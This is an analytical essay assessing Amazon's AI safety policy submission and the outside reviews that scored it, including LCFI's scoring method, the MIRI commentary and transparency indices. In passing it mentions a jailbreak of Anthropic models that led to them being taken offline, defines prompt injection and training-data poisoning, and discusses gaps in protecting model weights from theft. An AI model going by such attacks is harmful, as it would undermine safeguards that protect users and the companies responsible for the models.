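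The submission described nothing like what happened next. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. The next day the Commerce Department imposed export controls, and by 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that people could get the same results from other available models.

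In 2023 the UK government recommended that companies set up ways to tell governments about vulnerabilities and publish rules for deciding what to share with whom, but Amazon had described neither. Jassy may have been right to raise the problem, but the decision would be easier to judge if Amazon had published a rule about how serious a flaw must be before the company reports it to a government. Amazon also had mixed interests, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was selling Fable 5 itself.

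The day before Fable 5 returned to Bedrock, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, explained the company's position in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. Herzog wanted defenders to have frontier models early, without giving attackers the same advantage. Herzog thought the most important purpose of the safeguards was to keep attackers from using the models for deep vulnerability research. Amazon's red team had helped Anthropic strengthen those safeguards. When they are triggered, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

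Herzog gave no test results and did not say under what conditions AWS would refuse to host a model. For response times, Herzog pointed to commitments that Anthropic had just published, although the UK government had asked Amazon for its own commitments in 2023.

### Security

Amazon's security answer is its most concrete. It includes these controls:

- **Code.** A second engineer inspects every change before it goes in, and automated tests run on it.
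- **Logins.** Staff use multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, and software gets temporary credentials in place of permanent passwords.
- **Access.** People and programs get only the permissions they need ("least privilege"), and Amazon divides sensitive duties between different people.
- **Insiders.** Amazon monitors for suspicious behaviour, and a team of former law-enforcement staff investigates it.
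- **Data centres.** Staff who don't work in a building every day must give a business reason to enter. Their access covers a limited time and only the part of the building they need.
- **Testing.** Specialists try to break into new products before launch, using methods adapted to generative AI. Amazon hires outside firms as well and reassesses them every year.

Amazon also named attacks specific to AI, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, and poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data. It said it was defending against them with automated tests, safeguards during training and use, and further training of the models.

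Amazon devoted one sentence to model weights, writing that its logical and physical security protected the Titan models, "including their weights". Its general controls would help, but some don't address theft of the weights. The two-person rule, for example, applies to people who change code, so it wouldn't stop an employee from copying a file of weights. A single theft would be enough for Amazon to lose control of a model, because it could not recall a stolen model any more than an open one.

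Amazon did not say how many employees could copy the model weights, whether copying them required a second person's approval, or whether it expected its defences to hold against a foreign intelligence service or only against ordinary criminals. It may have had good answers. Some details would help an attacker, but Amazon could have given a rough number of employees or a type of attacker without revealing much.

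Bedrock's no-storage rule was the one direct conflict with the guide. The UK government recommended logging inputs to AI systems for security reasons too, because some attackers send a model huge numbers of queries and investigators need a record of them. Under the rule, Amazon had the classifiers' labels but not the text of the queries.

Amazon has since said a little more about weights, mostly in connection with hosting. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS says that Bedrock Mantle, a system it launched in 2025, offers "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights", but doesn't explain how it works. AWS also keeps each developer's models in a separate account that the developer can't enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. This protects customers' prompts from the developer, but it also means Anthropic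 depends on Amazon to guard the copies of Claude on Bedrock, which are more capable than anything Amazon was protecting when it wrote the submission.

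## How outside reviewers scored the submission

The 58% score comes from a review that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) at Cambridge published within days of the submission. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues used the guide's 42 practices as a marking scheme, which anyone could apply again:

1. For each practice, read what the company wrote. Give it 2 points if it meets the practice, 1 if it maybe does and 0 if it fails.
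2. Have at least two people independently assign and check each score.
3. Add up the points, to a maximum of 84, and turn the total into a percentage.
4. Give an A for 90% or more, a B from 80%, a C from 70%, a D from 60%, an E from 50% and an F below that.

Fifteen people scored the submission, nine of them named authors and six anonymous colleagues. They included AI safety researchers, forecasters and specialists in regulation and security. They put their scores in an open spreadsheet, where readers can change a mark and see how the total changes. Their article gives only each company's percentage and a short explanation, so the points in this table are calculated from the percentages.

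| Company | Score | Points (about) | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Training data, because it wrote only about users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Capability scaling, with its policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Capability scaling, where it pointed to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Capability scaling, with its policy still unpublished |
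| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Security and monitoring of misuse |

The reviewers found Amazon's answer quite short and less detailed than the others. They thought its section on the physical security of data centres was particularly strong. They took off points for reporting, writing that Amazon didn't mention risk management or model cards, consider sharing more information with governments, or commit to third-party audits.

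### What 49 points can mean

Amazon needed 51 points for a D, since 50 points come to 59.5%. If the reviewers had changed a single practice from "fails" to "meets", its grade would have gone up.

The percentage is a share of the available points, and a "maybe" earns half marks, so it can differ from the share of practices a company meets. The reviewers themselves confused the two when they wrote that no company was meeting more than 82% of the practices. Amazon could have reached its 49 points by meeting 24 practices, maybe meeting one and failing 17, or by meeting only seven and maybe meeting the other 35. A company whose statements were just vague enough to earn a "maybe" on all 42 practices would get 50% and an E.

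The reasons the reviewers gave also explain little of Amazon's 35-point loss. The guide's three practices on reporting are worth only six points in total, so Amazon must have lost at least 29 points on other practices. It probably lost some of them on capability scaling, which is worth 14 points, because it had named no conditions for stopping.

Every practice counts equally, so an area's weight depends on how many practices officials divided it into. Security is worth 16 points, nearly three times as much as reporting. A company could score nothing on capability scaling, get full marks on everything else and finish with 83%, which is higher than the score of Anthropic, the only one of the six companies that had published a scaling policy.

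Suppose, for illustration, that Amazon got all 16 points for security and none for capability scaling. Counting capability scaling double would cut its score to 50% (49 out of 98), while counting security double would raise it to 65% (65 out of 100), which is a D. A reader worried about future models might prefer to give capability scaling more weight, and a reader worried about theft might prefer to give security more.

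Small changes in scoring would be less likely to alter Amazon's rank than its grade. Amazon finished 13 points behind OpenAI and nine ahead of Meta. To match OpenAI, it would have needed higher marks on at least seven practices.

### Risk management and model cards

One of the reviewers' reasons is wrong as written. Amazon began its answer on evaluation with "Risk management involves a careful assessment", and mentioned risk management again when describing its work on technical standards. The reviewers may have been thinking only of Amazon's answer on reporting, which doesn't contain the word "risk", even though the government had asked about sharing information so that others could mitigate risks.

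The reviewers' point about model cards is more debatable. A model card is a short document that describes a model's purpose, performance and limitations. Amazon never used the term, but its AI Service Cards contain much of the same information, and most of its answer about reporting describes them. The reviewers should at least have mentioned the Service Cards.

In the reviewers' favour, no card for Titan existed yet. The public learns nothing about a particular model from a description of a format, so "maybe meets" seems a fairer mark than "meets". If the reviewers had given Amazon no points for the relevant practice, changing the mark to "maybe meets" would add one point and leave the company just short of a D.

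The reviewers were right about governments and audits. Amazon wrote that it shared its expertise through work with the White House and the United Nations, but it didn't offer to give any government information about a specific model. It did hire outside red teams, but a red team looks for failures and reports to the company that hired it, while an auditor checks the company against a set standard and gives an opinion that outsiders can use. Amazon also mentioned independent assessments of its security controls. These are closer to audits, but Amazon mentioned them in a passage about AWS customers' data, and they didn't cover whether Titan was dangerous.

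Elsewhere the reviewers were generous, giving all six companies, including Amazon, full marks for the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety". The five papers Amazon chose to describe were about fairness and privacy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the practice was worded too broadly.

The other five companies shared some of Amazon's gaps. According to the reviewers, none of the six invited outsiders to assess its training data, and none had prepared for the worst cases of misuse, for example with a way to withdraw a model quickly.

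### Objections to the review

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues introduced the guide as policies that companies "should be following". The UK government hadn't required companies to follow it, so Amazon's 58% score measures how much its text overlapped with a list of suggestions.

The reviewers also worked fast, scoring six companies on 42 practices in less than a week. That makes 252 scores, or at least 504 individual judgements if two people looked at each one. They called the result a rapid review and asked for criticism and more detailed analyses. Their article doesn't report how often the scorers disagreed.

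More fundamentally, the reviewers scored what companies had written, so a company with careful practices and a brief document would do worse than a careless company with a thorough one. This could have lowered Amazon's score on misuse, where it may have had an emergency plan that it didn't describe. It could also have raised Amazon's score on security, where the reviewers had to take its long list of controls on trust.

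### Soares and Gray

Nate Soares and Matthew Gray compared the same six policies in MIRI's commentary. They considered whether the policies were any good, while the LCFI reviewers had looked at whether they matched what the government wanted.

Soares and Gray both ranked Amazon fifth of the six companies, as the LCFI reviewers had, with only Meta below it. Soares, who had skimmed the documents, thought Amazon's policy was "far worse than Microsoft's", while Gray, who had read them more closely, thought it was only modestly worse. Soares would have failed all six companies, though some with "a much higher F" than others.

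Gray saw Amazon as an experienced technology company that wanted to sell products and took security seriously. In its answers on security, Amazon cited many things it had already done. Gray doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had security as impressive as Amazon's, but didn't know whether Amazon's AI teams met the same standard as the rest of the company. That uncertainty matters a lot for the security of Titan's weights, which the submission covers in only one sentence.

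The agreement on fifth place is weaker evidence than three independent verdicts, because Soares and Gray discussed their rankings, and Gray persuaded Soares to move Google DeepMind above Microsoft. They also filled gaps in the documents with what they already knew about the companies.

Gray observed that there is little to evaluate in such a document unless the company disputes the question or gives a plainly bad answer. For example, it is hard to tell whether it matters that one company pays up to $15,000 for a reported flaw and another pays $20,000, or whether Amazon, which named no figure, offered more or less. Gray concluded that a meaningful evaluation would probably have to draw on companies' track records and their other statements.

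### Other measurements of Amazon

Several teams have drawn on more of that record. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) used 100 yes-or-no indicators to score developers on how much they had made public about their main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* looked for public evidence that Amazon and 15 other companies had kept those commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, which had rated such policies before.

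| Assessment | What the scorers examined | Amazon | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | The submission, against 42 practices | 58% | 48% to 82% |
| *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Public information on Titan Text, 100 indicators | 12 out of 100 | Average 37, highest 54 |
| Wan and colleagues | Amazon's own report on Nova Premier, 100 mostly new indicators | 39 out of 100 | Average 41, highest 95 |
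| *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* | Company documents up to the end of 2024, 30 indicators | 67% | Average 53%, highest 83% |
| Stelling and colleagues | The 2025 framework, 65 weighted criteria | 18% | Median 18%, highest 34% |

These percentages can't be compared directly. Amazon got 58% from the LCFI reviewers and 12 out of 100 from the transparency index in the same month. The LCFI reviewers could credit Amazon for stating that it reviewed its training data. The index team wanted facts about the data itself, the people who had worked on it and the computing power used in training, and Titan Text scored 0% on all three.

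It also scored 0% on risks and 20% on mitigations, the measures a developer takes to reduce those risks. These results bear more directly on safety and are consistent with the submission, in which Amazon listed many kinds of tests but published no scores.

Amazon's transparency score rose from 12 in 2023 to 39 in 2025, partly because the index's method changed. In 2023 the index team searched for public information itself. In 2024 it kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information, and Amazon scored 41. For 2025, Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and left only nine unchanged. Amazon lost two points that year, while Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all lost more.

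By then Amazon had become more open about risks, where it scored 40%, and mitigations, where it scored 60%. It still scored zero for the properties of its training data and for basic information about the model. It was also not among the four companies, out of 13, that had evaluated a model's risks before release and published the results at release. Nova Premier was already Amazon's flagship model in May 2025, but Amazon didn't publish its evaluation of the model's critical risks until July.

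Amazon satisfied 20 of the 30 indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tying with Meta behind four other companies. Weighting the eight commitments equally lowers its score from 67% to 61%. It scored six out of seven on public reporting, where the LCFI reviewers had marked it down. By the end of 2024 it had published a service card and a technical report for its Nova models, and the researchers accepted the card as evidence that Amazon reported limitations and suitable uses. They found no evidence that it shared non-public information with governments, so that gap remained.

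Some of the marks are questionable. The researchers gave Amazon nothing for external red teaming because they had found "no relevant evidence", even though Amazon had described it in the submission and they noted under another indicator that Amazon used external red teams for Nova. One more point would have raised Amazon's score to 70%. But they gave it a point for watermarking audio because Nova didn't produce audio at the time.

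Such disputes are normal in this kind of work. Two people scored every indicator for that study, and they initially agreed 76% of the time, even though the questions were simple yes-or-no ones. If the LCFI scorers agreed about as often, they would have initially disagreed on roughly ten of Amazon's 42 practices. Only two points separate an E from a D, so the letter grade deserves little weight.

SaferAI gave Amazon's 2025 framework 18%, compared with 58% for the submission, because it set a much harder test. The framework contains the risk thresholds that the submission lacked. But SaferAI's scorers gave less credit for "may consider" than for "will", and even a company that combined the best features of all 12 frameworks would have scored 51%. Amazon scored 23% on treating risks, 22% on governance, 16% on analysis and 11% on identifying risks.

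Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that they checked whether a commitment was present but couldn't judge whether it was well designed. A company could set its thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well for having them. They also scored only the frameworks, so, like the LCFI reviewers, they could have underrated a company that did more than it wrote down.

One review, *how are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting*, did try out companies' procedures. Testers sent trial reports through AI companies' channels for reporting flaws to see whether the channels worked. Amazon scored 6 out of 20, while Google and Nvidia got full marks. Listing a contact email and responding to queries would have earned 17 points, so Amazon can't have done both properly. Amazon had promised in the submission to investigate every report quickly.
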